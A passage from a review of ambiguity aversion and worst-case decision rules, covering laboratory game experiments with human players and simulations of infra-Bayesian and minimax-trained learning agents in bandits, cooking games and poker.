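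Half of the ambiguity-averse participants in Baillon and colleagues' experiment seemed to hedge, which is the best evidence that people behave as the rule prescribes. But the experimenters tossed the coin for them, and the hedge paid 2 per cent more than the alternative. Baillon and colleagues also can't rule out that these participants were following a simpler rule of thumb.

None of the urn experiments tested over-randomisation directly. Participants had no information that favoured one colour, so flipping a coin lost them nothing on average. A direct test would resemble the matching game with a range from 0.49 to 0.99, where flipping a coin loses 2.4 on average at the midpoint. Fewer people would probably hedge at that loss than when hedging loses them nothing. Over-randomisation is more likely in someone who calculates the maximin choice and follows it exactly, or in someone who has just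 heard a persuasive explanation of the coin that left out the expected loss.

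## Laboratory experiments with human players

The hedging experiments mostly used urns and bags of chips. People may treat an unknown opponent differently, because they can put themselves in the opponent's place and wonder what she expects of them. Economists and psychologists have therefore studied strategic ambiguity in games between people. Many participants choose the safe action, but it is hard to establish why, since risk aversion, pessimistic beliefs and confusion can all lead to that choice. It is also hard to establish whether they would have earned more by taking a chance.

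### Choosing an opponent

In Pulford and Colman's (2007) *Ambiguous games*, 195 participants chose between a known-risk game and an ambiguous one, then chose a strategy in the game they had picked. In the known-risk game, the co-player was indifferent between her strategies, so the participant had no reason to expect one more than another. In the ambiguous game, the co-player belonged to one of several types, each with a different strategy that was always best.

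Participants generally preferred the known-risk game. The researchers had told half of them that the types were equally likely. Among participants who expected to wait a week for the result, those who had been told this were significantly less averse to the ambiguous game than those who had not. Ambiguity aversion predicts this difference, because the information replaces unknown odds with known ones.

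But someone who knows that the types are equally likely faces the same odds in both games. If he still prefers the known-risk game, he must have another reason, such as a dislike of odds that arise in two steps. Complexity may also matter, since participants felt more confident when each player had only two strategies. The two games were meant to be equivalent, so a preference for the known-risk game shouldn't have lowered anyone's average payoff.

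In *Strategic uncertainty attitudes*, a 2025 conference paper, Stanek and Krcal study games in which two players each have two actions and neither knows everything about the other's payoffs. They change the payoffs to alter how much the probability of the other player's action is likely to vary, while keeping the equilibrium actions and equilibrium payoffs the same. For example, a player might put the chance of one action at about 50 per cent in two games, but think it could be anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent in one and from 10 to 90 per cent in the other. Participants chose between pairs of such games and showed an aversion to the more uncertain ones. Differences in equilibrium payoffs can't explain this aversion, because there were none. The conference abstract doesn't report how much people would give up to avoid the uncertainty.

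### A safe option in a coordination game

Other experiments put the safe action inside the game. Kelsey and le Roux (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game*, recruited 80 students in Delhi and Exeter. Half of them chose between left, middle and right, and the other half chose between top and bottom. A student in the first role received these payoffs:

| His choice | She chooses top | She chooses bottom |
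|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 300 |
| Middle | 100 | 0 |
| Right | x | x |

The row player earns 300 if she chooses top and the column player chooses middle, and 100 if she chooses bottom and he chooses left. Each player prefers a different way of coordinating. If he chooses right, she earns 50 from top and 55 from bottom. The safe payoff x took six values between 60 and 260, and the players learned no results between rounds.

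Under ordinary game theory, he should choose left whenever x, his payoff from right, is 120 or more. Middle never pays more than 100, so he should always prefer right to middle. If she works this out, she should choose bottom, which is better for her than top whether he chooses left or right. He can then choose left and collect 300. But 73 per cent of the students in his role chose right when it paid 120, and 98 per cent did when it paid 260.

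The players who chose right, the safe option, were often wise to do so. About half of the students in the opposing role chose top, so left earned only about 150 on average, and right paid more than that at four of the six values of x. A player who doubted that his opponent would follow the argument was correct, and he could prefer the safe option without being averse to ambiguity.

Choosing right did reduce average earnings at x = 120, by about 30. Kelsey and le Roux explain this choice with the neo-additive formula described earlier. A fully pessimistic player who expects bottom values left at 300(1 − δ), where δ is the weight he gives to ambiguity. He therefore chooses right, with its safe 120, if δ is above 0.6, slightly more than the 0.5 that an earlier study had estimated. If he expects top and bottom equally often, he values left at 150(1 − δ) and chooses right if δ is above 0.2. The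 δ that a researcher infers therefore depends heavily on what the player is assumed to have expected.

Risk aversion can also explain the main pattern without any ambiguity. Suppose a player is sure that top and bottom are equally likely, and his utility is the square root of the payoff. He then values left the same as a certain payoff of 75, so he chooses left when the safe payoff is 60 and right at every higher value tested, as most participants did. Kelsey and le Roux suggest testing this explanation by matching people with a computer that plays top and bottom with known frequencies, but they did not run this version.

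The 30 per cent who took the safe 60 are harder to defend, because choosing left with probability 1/4 and middle with probability 3/4 would have averaged 75 whatever the opponent did. But a risk-averse player might prefer a certain 60 to a gamble that averages 75. Some people may also have chosen the safe option out of habit, since this was the last round and that option had been worth at least 120 in each of the previous five.

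Confusion probably doesn't explain most of the safe play. Students of quantitative subjects chose the safe option more often than other students did. We would expect the opposite if people chose it because they couldn't follow the game.

### The same people and an urn

Kelsey and le Roux alternated the games with bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of 90. Thirty balls were red, and the rest were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. When every colour paid 100, 57 of the 80 students bet on red. When red paid 95 and blue and yellow still paid 100, 29 of those 57 switched to blue or yellow. Choices in the urn rounds were almost uncorrelated with choices in the games.

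Kelsey and le Roux conclude that people perceive more ambiguity in the games than in the urn. They suggest that people assume the urn's two unknown colours are present in equal numbers, but make no similar assumption about an opponent's choice. However, left would earn an average of 150 if top and bottom were equally likely, and most of the safe payoffs in the game were higher than that, so the safe option usually didn't lower a player's average payoff the way red did.

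A closer comparison is between the game with a safe payoff of 120, which is 20 per cent below that average, and the urn round in which red paid 80, or 20 per cent less than the other colours. In the game, 73 per cent chose the safe option, while 30 per cent chose red in the urn round. Some of this large gap may reflect a dislike of risk, because the safe option in the game removed all risk, while a bet on red still lost two times in three.

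The payment method may also have led the urn rounds to understate how many of these students disliked ambiguity. Students were paid for one game and one urn round chosen by dice, and this random choice gave them the accidental hedge that Baillon and colleagues studied.

### Complements, substitutes and unfamiliar opponents

If ambiguity causes the safe play, players should play safe more often against a more ambiguous opponent, in games of both strategic complements and strategic substitutes. Kelsey and le Roux (2016), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Decision-making*, tried to make opponents more ambiguous by changing their country. They recruited 181 students and used two games of each kind, with three actions per player. One group played against local opponents. In another, students at Exeter played against Indian students whose choices the researchers had already collected.

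The table shows the share of players who chose the ambiguity-safe action in each role where that action differed from the Nash equilibrium. For the substitutes game with several equilibria, the comparison is with the equilibrium that paid both players equally.

| Game and role | Local opponent | Foreign opponent |
|---|---|---|
| First complements game, row player | 63% | 83% |
| Second complements game, row player | 73% | 87% |
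| First substitutes game, row player | 50% | 50% |
| Second substitutes game, row player | 67% | 67% |
| First substitutes game, column player | 80% | 71% |
| Second substitutes game, column player | 77% | 65% |

Safe play was common in both kinds of game, as the theory predicts for pessimistic players, but facing a foreign opponent did not reliably increase it. The share of safe choices rose in games with complements and stayed the same or fell in games with substitutes, and across all the games the groups did not differ significantly. With about 30 people in each role, chance could explain most of these differences.

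A third group chose an action against each kind of opponent. In the complements games, its row players chose the safe action less often against foreigners, the opposite of the pattern in the table. The opponent's country therefore seems to have been a poor way to vary ambiguity. Participants' choices also affected the earnings of local opponents but not foreign ones, so the two kinds of opponent differed in more than ambiguity. In the first substitutes game, 40 per cent of row players with local opponents chose the action that could give both players an equal payoff, so fairness probably mattered to some of them.

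Kelsey and le Roux describe a 2008 experiment by Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper that used more contrasting opponents and produced a clearer result. Participants played against another student, a successful professor of game theory, or an experimenter's grandmother who knew nothing about economic strategy. They chose the safe action significantly more often against the grandmother than against the professor in every kind of game.

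This is hard to explain by supposing that people expected the grandmother to be cautious, because that belief would make safe play more attractive with complements but less attractive with substitutes. People may still have held a precise belief that she would choose at random, which could make the safe action attractive without any ambiguity.

Di Mauro and Castro (2011) compared known and unknown odds more directly. Participants in their public goods experiment knew that a computer simulated the other player, so they had no reason to contribute out of kindness or to earn kindness in return. According to Kelsey and le Roux, participants contributed significantly more when the odds of the computer's behaviour were unknown than when they were known. This supports the prediction that pessimistic players do more when efforts are substitutes. However, the result may not carry over to human opponents,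 because a computer has no intentions.

### Separating risk from ambiguity

Calford (2017), in *Uncertainty Aversion in Game Theory*, measured both ambiguity aversion and risk aversion in 206 students in Vancouver to find out which causes safe play. Each student chose between winning 30.10 Canadian dollars if a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown share of red balls was red, and winning 30 dollars if a ball drawn from a half-red urn was red. Students who gave up the extra ten cents counted as ambiguity averse. To measure risk aversion, the study had each student choose between a certain 15 dollars and gambles on the half-red urn, the riskiest of which paid 25 or 10 dollars.

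The students then played a game in which one player chooses A, B or C and the other chooses X or Y. A pays 25 dollars against X and 14 against Y, B pays 14 against X and 25 against Y, and C pays 18 against either. A player who maximises expected dollars never chooses C, because whatever he believes about his opponent's choice, either A or B is worth at least 19.50. If his opponent knows this, she chooses X, which pays her 20 dollars instead of 12 when he avoids C. He should therefore choose A. This argument fails if he is so averse to risk or ambiguity that C becomes a sensible choice.

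In another treatment, Calford gave new participants the opponent's role and showed them choices made by a previous participant. Some saw both the urn choice and the risk choice before they chose between X and Y. The table gives the results for people who made no mistakes on the comprehension questions.

| Attitudes of the player choosing A, B or C | Share of these players who chose A | Share of opponents who chose X after seeing these attitudes |
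|---|---|---|
| Little risk aversion, no ambiguity aversion | 74% | 100% |
| Little risk aversion, ambiguity averse | 58% | 92% |
| High risk aversion, no ambiguity aversion | 61% | 56% |
| High risk aversion, ambiguity averse | 41% | 30% |

Ambiguity aversion and risk aversion appear to have similar effects on a person's own choice. Ambiguity aversion lowered the share choosing A by 16 percentage points among people with little risk aversion, and high risk aversion lowered it by 13 points among people without ambiguity aversion. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but the combined drop from 74 to 41 per cent was. Calford counts choices of A rather than choices of C, so the people who avoided A include some who gambled on B.

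Of the people who disliked risk, 55 per cent also disliked ambiguity, compared with 25 per cent of those with little risk aversion. Any study that measures only one of these attitudes therefore risks attributing some of the other's effect to it. If Calford had ignored ambiguity aversion, high risk aversion would have seemed to lower the share choosing A by 20 percentage points instead of 13.

When Calford added back the people who had made mistakes, the share choosing A still fell from 67 per cent in the least averse group to 32 per cent in the most averse, so comprehension was not the main cause.

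Ivanov (2011), in *Attitudes to ambiguity in one-shot normal-form games*, inferred participants' attitudes from their play. In his main treatment he classed 22 per cent as ambiguity averse, 46 per cent as neutral and 32 per cent as ambiguity loving, which conflicts with the idea that most people avoid strategic ambiguity. Kelsey and le Roux report that he found 62 per cent to be risk averse, which suggests that risk aversion could account for more safe play than ambiguity aversion.

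To separate the two, Ivanov needed to know what participants expected their opponents to do. Calford points out that Ivanov asked them without paying for accuracy. Errors in these answers can distort the classification. Suppose a partnership player believes that q is 0.5 and joins, but carelessly reports 0.3. He then appears to love ambiguity, because joining looks like a bad bet given the belief he reported. A generous player can also appear to love ambiguity. Joining gives the other player 10 if she joins too, so he may join for her sake even if he thinks she probably won't. Ivanov's participants may have had such motives, since some seem to have chosen actions that raised the two players' total earnings.

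### Expecting caution from others

The last column of Calford's table shows that people adjust to another person's caution when they can see it. All the participants who saw an opponent with neither kind of aversion chose X, but only 30 per cent did when the opponent had both. They had reason to choose Y instead, because it pays 22 dollars against the safe option, while X pays 12.

Players responded more to an opponent's risk choice than to his urn choice. When an opponent had little risk aversion, learning that he was ambiguity averse barely changed their behaviour. But Calford showed a separate group only the urn choice, and there the share choosing X fell from 96 per cent for neutral opponents to 67 per cent for ambiguity-averse ones. The published version, *Uncertainty aversion in game theory* (2020), also reports that both kinds of information had significant effects, and that information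 about risk attitudes had the larger one.

This supports the assumption in the theory of worst-case rules that one player's caution can change what another player does. The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, where people rarely see a record of each other's choices between gambles. When Calford asked participants to guess an opponent's attitudes without this record, their guesses had no clear relation to how they played. He concludes that people normally have only weak beliefs about how cautious others are.

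People may also guard against behaviour that almost never happens. Kelsey and le Roux describe a 2016 study by Greiner in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money. Proposers acted differently when the other person could reject even a fair offer, although participants did not reject equal splits. Greiner found this in several bargaining games and in different groups of participants. This is good evidence of excessive caution, because proposers with accurate beliefs about the other players would not have needed the precaution.

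### Trust and insensitivity

In the matching-probability experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues randomly assigned 248 students to bet on one of three sources of uncertainty. On both indices, zero means that a person treats unknown odds like known ones.

| Source of uncertainty | Participants | Average ambiguity aversion, b | Average insensitivity, a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on cards | 88 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
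| Partner's choice of snack | 80 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Partner's move in the trust game | 80 | −0.05 | 0.28 |

On average, students disliked ambiguity about the cards but not about their partners. Neither average for partners differed significantly from zero. Li and colleagues suggest that people feel more competent to judge a fellow student than a deck that an experimenter has marked. This finding appears to contradict Kelsey and le Roux, who found more avoidance of ambiguity in games than with urns. The two results are compatible if much of the safe play in games is a response to risk, because risk aversion affects the choice of a certain payoff in a game but does not affect matching probabilities.

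Students were, however, more insensitive to the likelihood of a partner's move in the trust game than to the other two uncertainties. To see what this does to behaviour, suppose that a person's matching probability rises in a straight line with his belief, and that he has no general aversion to ambiguity. Then

> matching probability = a/2 + (1 − a) × believed probability.

With a = 0.28, someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other player will join treats it as 79 per cent, and he treats a 20 per cent chance as 28 per cent. In the partnership game with a safe payoff of 4, he joins when he believes q is above 0.36, instead of 0.4, so he is slightly too bold. If the safe payoff were 7, he would join only when he believed q was above 0.78, instead of 0.7, so he would be too cautious. The same attitude makes him too cautious when an action needs a high probability of success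 and too bold when it needs a low one.

People can also differ in ambiguity aversion even when there is none on average. In an earlier study of the trust game, Li and colleagues found that ambiguity aversion reduces trust. A few very averse people may therefore refuse to trust their partners even if the average person is not reluctant to.

### Underestimating how predictable people are

In *Attitudes to uncertainty in a strategic setting*, Li, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) found strong insensitivity in a game where people were trying to be predictable. They asked 105 University of Warwick students to rank sets of three items, such as a lion, a giraffe and a hippo, in the order they thought another participant would choose. Matching the other person could earn them 20 pounds. The students then forecast which items others had put first and valued bets on those choices, using matching probabilities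 among other methods.

| Item | Share who ranked it first | Average forecast | Average matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 94% | 74% | 70% |
| Lion | 92% | 62% | 67% |
| Rose | 88% | 60% | 69% |
| Strawberry | 47% | 42% | 49% |
| Hippo | 2% | 16% | 29% |
| Emerald | 0% | 13% | 24% |

Nearly everyone ranked lion first, but the average student thought there was about a one in three chance that another student would not rank it first. People often recognised the obvious answer but underestimated how obvious it was to others.

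On average, the students overvalued bets on single items and undervalued bets on pairs, such as "lion or giraffe". If most of them had been ambiguity averse, they would have undervalued both. In each set, the average matching probabilities for the single items added up to between 115 and 133 per cent, instead of 100, and those for the pairs to between 169 and 187 per cent, instead of 200. These averages give an ambiguity aversion index between −0.06 and 0.06 and an insensitivity index between 0.38 and 0.48. Ambiguity aversion was nearly absent, as in the trust experiment, and insensitivity was even higher.

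Of the 105 students, 15 consistently undervalued the bets, 31 consistently overvalued them, and 57 overvalued bets on single items but undervalued bets on pairs. A researcher might therefore have concluded that most students disliked ambiguity after offering only bets on pairs, or that most enjoyed it after offering only bets on single items.

Li, Loomes and Pogrebna doubt that this pattern reflects an attitude to ambiguity. Some of it may come from error, because someone unsure about a very high probability has more room to guess too low than too high. They also consider support theory, in which people judge a possibility by the evidence that comes to mind for it. Someone who considers the lion and the giraffe separately may think of more reasons for each than when he considers "lion or giraffe" together. In either case, he might avoid a good bet on another person simply because he had misjudged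 the odds.

### How much the caution cost

The Warwick experiment also measures the cost, since students stated the sure amount they considered as good as each bet. A bet that paid 20 pounds if another participant had put lion first was worth 18.40 pounds on average, but students valued it at only about 12. Risk aversion explains part of this gap, but someone who knew the true odds and had square-root utility would still have valued the bet at about 17 pounds. Most of the remaining five pounds must come from other causes, such as mistaken forecasts. Students made the opposite mistake with unlikely items, valuing a bet on hippo at about 5 pounds when it was worth only about 40 pence.

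Calford's game allows a similar calculation for safe play. Among participants who had no information about their opponent, about 72 per cent chose X. Against them, the average earnings in Canadian dollars were

> A: 0.72 × 25 + 0.28 × 14 = 21.90
>
> B: 0.72 × 14 + 0.28 × 25 = 17.10
>
> C: 18.

A player who took the safe option therefore gave up about 3.90, or 18 per cent of what A would have earned. A player with square-root utility would also have done better with A, which he would have valued at 21.60. If players had known the odds, only a much more risk-averse one would have had reason to choose C. This makes Calford's game a clearer case of over-caution than Kelsey and le Roux's, in which most of the safe payoffs were higher than the average earnings from left. But it doesn't show that ambiguity aversion caused the loss, because a moderately risk-averse player who wrongly believed that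 X and Y were equally likely could also choose C.

These losses occurred in first encounters. Kelsey and le Roux gave no feedback between rounds, and Calford let each person play each game only once in a given role, because repeated play would have reduced the uncertainty he wanted to study. People who saw how often others chose X might soon have switched to A, but those who chose C and saw only their own payoffs would have had no new reason to switch.

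## Simulations and learning agents

A programmer who writes both the agent and its environment knows the agent's beliefs, its decision rule and the true odds, whereas researchers who observe human players have to infer what the players believed. The programmer can therefore calculate how much the agent loses and saves by being cautious. However, the programmer also chooses which situations the agent meets, and that choice often determines which rule performs best.

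### An agent that never switches

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) programmed a simple version of the infra-Bayesian agent described earlier, which uses maximin within a hypothesis and ordinary probabilities across hypotheses. This version can handle only repeated choices from a short list. As a check, they gave the agent a single belief set with one member, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian learner.

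In one test, a two-armed bandit problem, the agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers, called arms. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. Before every pull, an unknown mechanism resets each arm's chance of giving a reward, keeping it between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent's worst case is 0.3 with arm 1 and 0.4 with arm 2, so it always pulls arm 2, even if arm 1 keeps giving higher rewards.

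Aryal and colleagues call this correct under Knightian uncertainty, because the mechanism may be hostile and could make arm 1 look attractive, then lower its chances once the agent chooses it. Past results would then not help predict the next pull. The agent's worst-case loss is also smaller than that of the Bayesian agents in the comparison. It loses 0.3 per pull if arm 1 stays at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4, while a Bayesian who wrongly favours arm 1 can lose 0.5. But those Bayesians were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, and the researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian who gave every combination equal weight would also pull arm 2.

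A minimax regret player would pull arm 1 with probability 3/8, which limits the loss to about 0.19 per pull. An agent can do better by learning. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2002 that an agent can learn even in a hostile bandit if it picks arms at random and gradually favours the one that has given more reward. The mechanism has to set the chances without information about which arm the agent has drawn, so it can't reliably penalise a switch. Over 10,000 pulls, a standard algorithm of this kind has an expected total reward at most about 170 below what the better arm would have given.

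Such a learner is still guaranteed about 3,830 on average, compared with 4,000 for the agent that never switches. If arm 1 stays at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4, the learner earns at least 6,830 and the other agent still earns 4,000. Never switching is therefore correct by strict maximin, but it can forgo 2,830 in exchange for a guarantee that is only about 170 higher.

### The trap bandit

In a second test, the infra-Bayesian agent does learn. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The agent assigns probabilities to which arm pays more often but none to whether the world is risky.

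The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected payoff. The regret figures are totals for a whole run.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
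| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. That arm is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, 9.6 less than the other arm. In a typical risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the trapped arm once and then avoids it. The Bayesian agent that expects safety pulls it about 63 times, because nothing reveals the trap before the first catastrophe.

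In a safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives the higher reward and then avoids it, because that arm might be a trap. This loses 0.4 on almost every pull. The Bayesian with accurate beliefs loses almost nothing in a typical run but has a catastrophe in 1.5 per cent of runs. Counting each catastrophe at its full loss of 1,000 adds only about 15 to the Bayesian's average loss, which is still lower than the infra-Bayesian agent's.

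Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how common risky worlds are. Avoiding the better arm throughout loses 40 in a safe world, while pulling it throughout loses 960 in a risky one. If a share w of worlds is risky, avoiding it is better when

> 960w > 40(1 − w), or w > 4 per cent.

A Bayesian who put the chance of a risky world above about 4 per cent would therefore also avoid the better arm. The median regret of 610 is for a Bayesian who is 99 per cent sure the world is safe when 99 per cent of worlds are risky. The infra-Bayesian agent is useful where someone might make such an extreme mistake, but wasteful if reasonable estimates are available.

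In this test, the agent is uncertain about which type of world it is in, and nothing in that world predicts or responds to the agent. Aryal and colleagues include another agent only in a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a visible dollar behind. When the predictor is more than 55 per cent accurate, the agent takes only the closed box, the choice that earns the most on average. But the agent knows the predictor's accuracy and the payoffs in advance, so this problem contains no strategic ambiguity either.

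### Training with the worst partners

Research on ad hoc teamwork comes closer to the partnership problem. In ad hoc teamwork, agents have to cooperate with partners they have never met, without being able to make arrangements beforehand. Programmers usually train such an agent with a varied group of artificial partners, picking each one equally often. The agent then does well on average with that group, but it may do badly with a type of partner that is rare in the group and common elsewhere.

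In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) let an adversary choose how often each partner appears in training. As the agent improves with some partners, the adversary shifts training towards those with whom the agent still scores badly. If training reaches a solution to this game, the agent has the highest possible worst-case score over the training partners, so the method is maximin with those partners as the belief set. In another version, the adversary maximises the agent's regret instead of minimising its score.

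The two versions differ most when some partners are hopeless. Suppose the agent can score up to 10 with one partner but gets 0 with another whatever it does. An adversary who wants a low score always picks the hopeless partner, so the agent always scores 0 and has nothing to learn from. The agent's regret with that partner is 0, because no behaviour would have scored higher. An adversary who wants high regret therefore picks the other partner, with whom the agent has up to 10 to gain.

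To use regret, the programmer has to estimate the best possible score with each partner, which takes a lot of computing. Villin and colleagues suggest that the simpler maximin version is adequate if the agent's behaviour makes at least some difference with every partner, but their results with the Prisoner's Dilemma show that this condition can be too weak.

In their version, two players choose three times between cooperating and defecting. In each round, both get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The researchers trained agents with nine simple partners, including one that always defects, and tested them with 512 slightly altered versions. Some tests also paired an agent with a copy of itself.

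| Training method | Average score, training partners | Lowest score, training partners | Largest regret, training partners | Average score, new partners | Lowest score, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Every partner equally often | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
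| Copies of itself only | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

The constant defector isn't hopeless by the researchers' definition, because defecting against it earns 1 per round and cooperating earns nothing. It is still the worst partner, so the adversary ended up choosing only the defector. The maximin agent learned to defect and never learned how to respond to cooperation. Its largest regret was 9, which equals what each of two copies loses when both defect throughout and earn 3 instead of 12.

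An agent could avoid much of this loss without lowering its worst-case score. It could defect in the first round and start cooperating if its partner had cooperated. A constant defector never cooperates, so the agent would still score 3 in the worst case. Maximin training doesn't favour this improvement, because what the agent does after a partner cooperates doesn't affect its score with the worst partner. The regret-trained agent gave up 0.74 of its lowest score with the training partners but reduced its largest regret by more than half.

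However, over-caution didn't always lower the average score. The maximin agent had the highest average with the new partners. One likely reason is that the alterations made the partners' responses more random, which reduces the reward for cooperating with them.

### The cooking test

Villin and colleagues also trained agents to play a cooking game in which two chefs share a kitchen and each sees only the area nearby. They must fetch tomatoes, cook them and deliver the soup without getting in each other's way, and each soup earns both players 20 points. The ten training partners differed in how much they cared about the other player's reward and how much they disliked losses. The table gives the scores with ten new partners trained in the same way, and with ready-made partners from Melting Pot, a collection of tests for groups of agents.

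| Training method | Average score, new partners | Lowest score, new partners | Largest regret, new partners | Average score, Melting Pot | Lowest score, Melting Pot | Largest regret, Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 | 273.8 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Minimax regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| Every partner equally often | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 | 171.8 | 106.3 | 228.1 |
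| Copies of itself only | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 | 101.2 | 29.0 | 293.4 |

Maximin did best here by almost every measure. With the new partners, the maximin agent averaged the equivalent of nearly ten soups, compared with between seven and eight for an agent that met every training partner equally often. The maximin agent even had the highest average with the training partners, although meeting them equally often should in principle maximise that average.

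The researchers suggest that their estimates of the best possible scores may have been too rough, which would have misdirected the regret version. They also suggest that the adversary may have helped the agent learn by moving it on to harder partners as it improved. In one kitchen, an agent that trained equally often with every partner made almost no progress with at least one of them. Each method had only three training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

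The cooking game also has no safe action like staying out of a partnership. To score better with its worst partner, an agent has to learn to cook with that partner, and those skills are useful with others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the best response to the worst partner is to stop cooperating. As a further precaution in the cooking game, the researchers made the adversary pick a random partner 5 per cent of the time, so the agent kept playing with the rest of the group.

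### When the worst partner is a saboteur

The adversary in the cooking test could choose only among ten partners that had all learned to cook. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) tested an adversary that can invent partners. Its method, also called ROTATE, repeatedly creates a partner with whom the current agent has high regret, adds it to a collection, and trains the agent with partners from the whole collection. The paper compared this method with Minimax Return, which creates partners that make the agent's score as low as possible.

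The researchers tested the agents in a food-gathering game and five cooking layouts, with 9 to 13 competent partners in each. The table shows four of the six tasks. In the worst-partner columns, 1 is the best score they found anyone could achieve with that partner.

| Task | Average score, ROTATE | Average score, Minimax Return | Worst partner, ROTATE | Worst partner, Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
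| Food gathering (share of food eaten) | 89.5% | 19.0% | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Forced Coordination kitchen | 107.0 | 36.3 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Counter Circuit kitchen | 83.2 | 64.6 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Asymmetric Advantages kitchen | 251.7 | 258.6 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

ROTATE was also ahead in the other two kitchens. Minimax Return did badly even with its worst partner, although it had trained for the worst case. Its training partners were saboteurs, so the agent learned little about working with someone competent. The method did well only in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where each cook has everything needed to work alone and a bad partner can do little harm.

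This explains why maximin did so well in the earlier cooking test and so badly here. Both methods guard against the worst partner in the belief set, but the set in the cooking test contained only trained cooks, whereas here the adversary could create a partner who ruined everything. Allowing such a partner is like extending the range for q down to zero in the partnership game.

Wang and colleagues also show that regret doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the agent chooses A or B while a partner chooses X or Y, and both receive the same payoff:

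| | Partner chooses X | Partner chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 5 | 1 |
| Agent chooses B | 5 | 0 |

If the partner chooses X, the agent gets 5 whatever it does, so its regret is zero. If the partner chooses Y, an agent that chooses A with probability p has a regret of 1 − p. An adversary who maximises regret therefore creates a partner who chooses Y, which is also the partner who lowers the score most. Such an adversary avoids partners with whom the agent's choice makes no difference, but it can still create bad partners with whom the agent can make a small mistake.

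ROTATE therefore also rewards the adversary for creating competent partners. It adds λ times the best possible score with the partner to the regret that the adversary maximises. In this example, the partner who chooses X is worth 5λ to the adversary and the one who chooses Y is worth 1 − p + λ, so the adversary prefers the useful partner, X, whenever λ is above 1/4.

A partner can still pass this test by cooperating only while the game follows the course that its ideal partner would take, and sabotaging it otherwise. To prevent this, ROTATE measures competence from every situation that arises during training as well as from the start of the game. Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-round game that either player can end with a penalty. When the adversary maximised regret measured only from the start of the game, it produced partners that were almost certain to end the game in more than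 a third of the possible situations, whereas ROTATE's partners almost never did so.

Partners can also be too accommodating, and an agent that trains only with such partners may get little practice in adapting. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, agents cooperated best with new partners when λ was intermediate, while a higher λ helped in the food-gathering game. The right amount of caution therefore varied between tasks even when the researchers knew the payoffs exactly.

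They also paired the agents with programs that imitate recordings of human players in the five kitchens. ROTATE achieved between 61 and 87 per cent of what two copies of the imitation program scored together. Minimax Return ranged from 25 per cent in the Forced Coordination kitchen to 80 per cent in Counter Circuit. These programs resemble people more than the other test partners do, but they can't adapt to a new partner as people can.

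### Trading safety for payoff in poker

Poker programmers had already worked on how much protection to give up for better average results. In two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent but wins relatively little from a weak one. A program that plays the best reply to a particular opponent can win much more, but it can lose heavily if its model of that opponent is wrong.

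*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a compromise, the restricted Nash response. The program solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the program most. It plays an equilibrium strategy at p = 0 and the best reply to the model at p = 1. A fully pessimistic player with neo-additive preferences makes a similar calculation, with 1 − δ in place of p.

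Rock, paper, scissors shows how the compromise works. Suppose the winner of a round gains 1 from the loser, and the model predicts that the opponent will choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Trust in the model, p | Strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Average gain in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each option equally often | 0 | 0 |
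| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy gets two-thirds of the possible gain with one-third of the risk. Johanson and colleagues found a similar advantage in Texas hold'em, where their strategies were much safer than best replies but still exploited an opponent's weaknesses.

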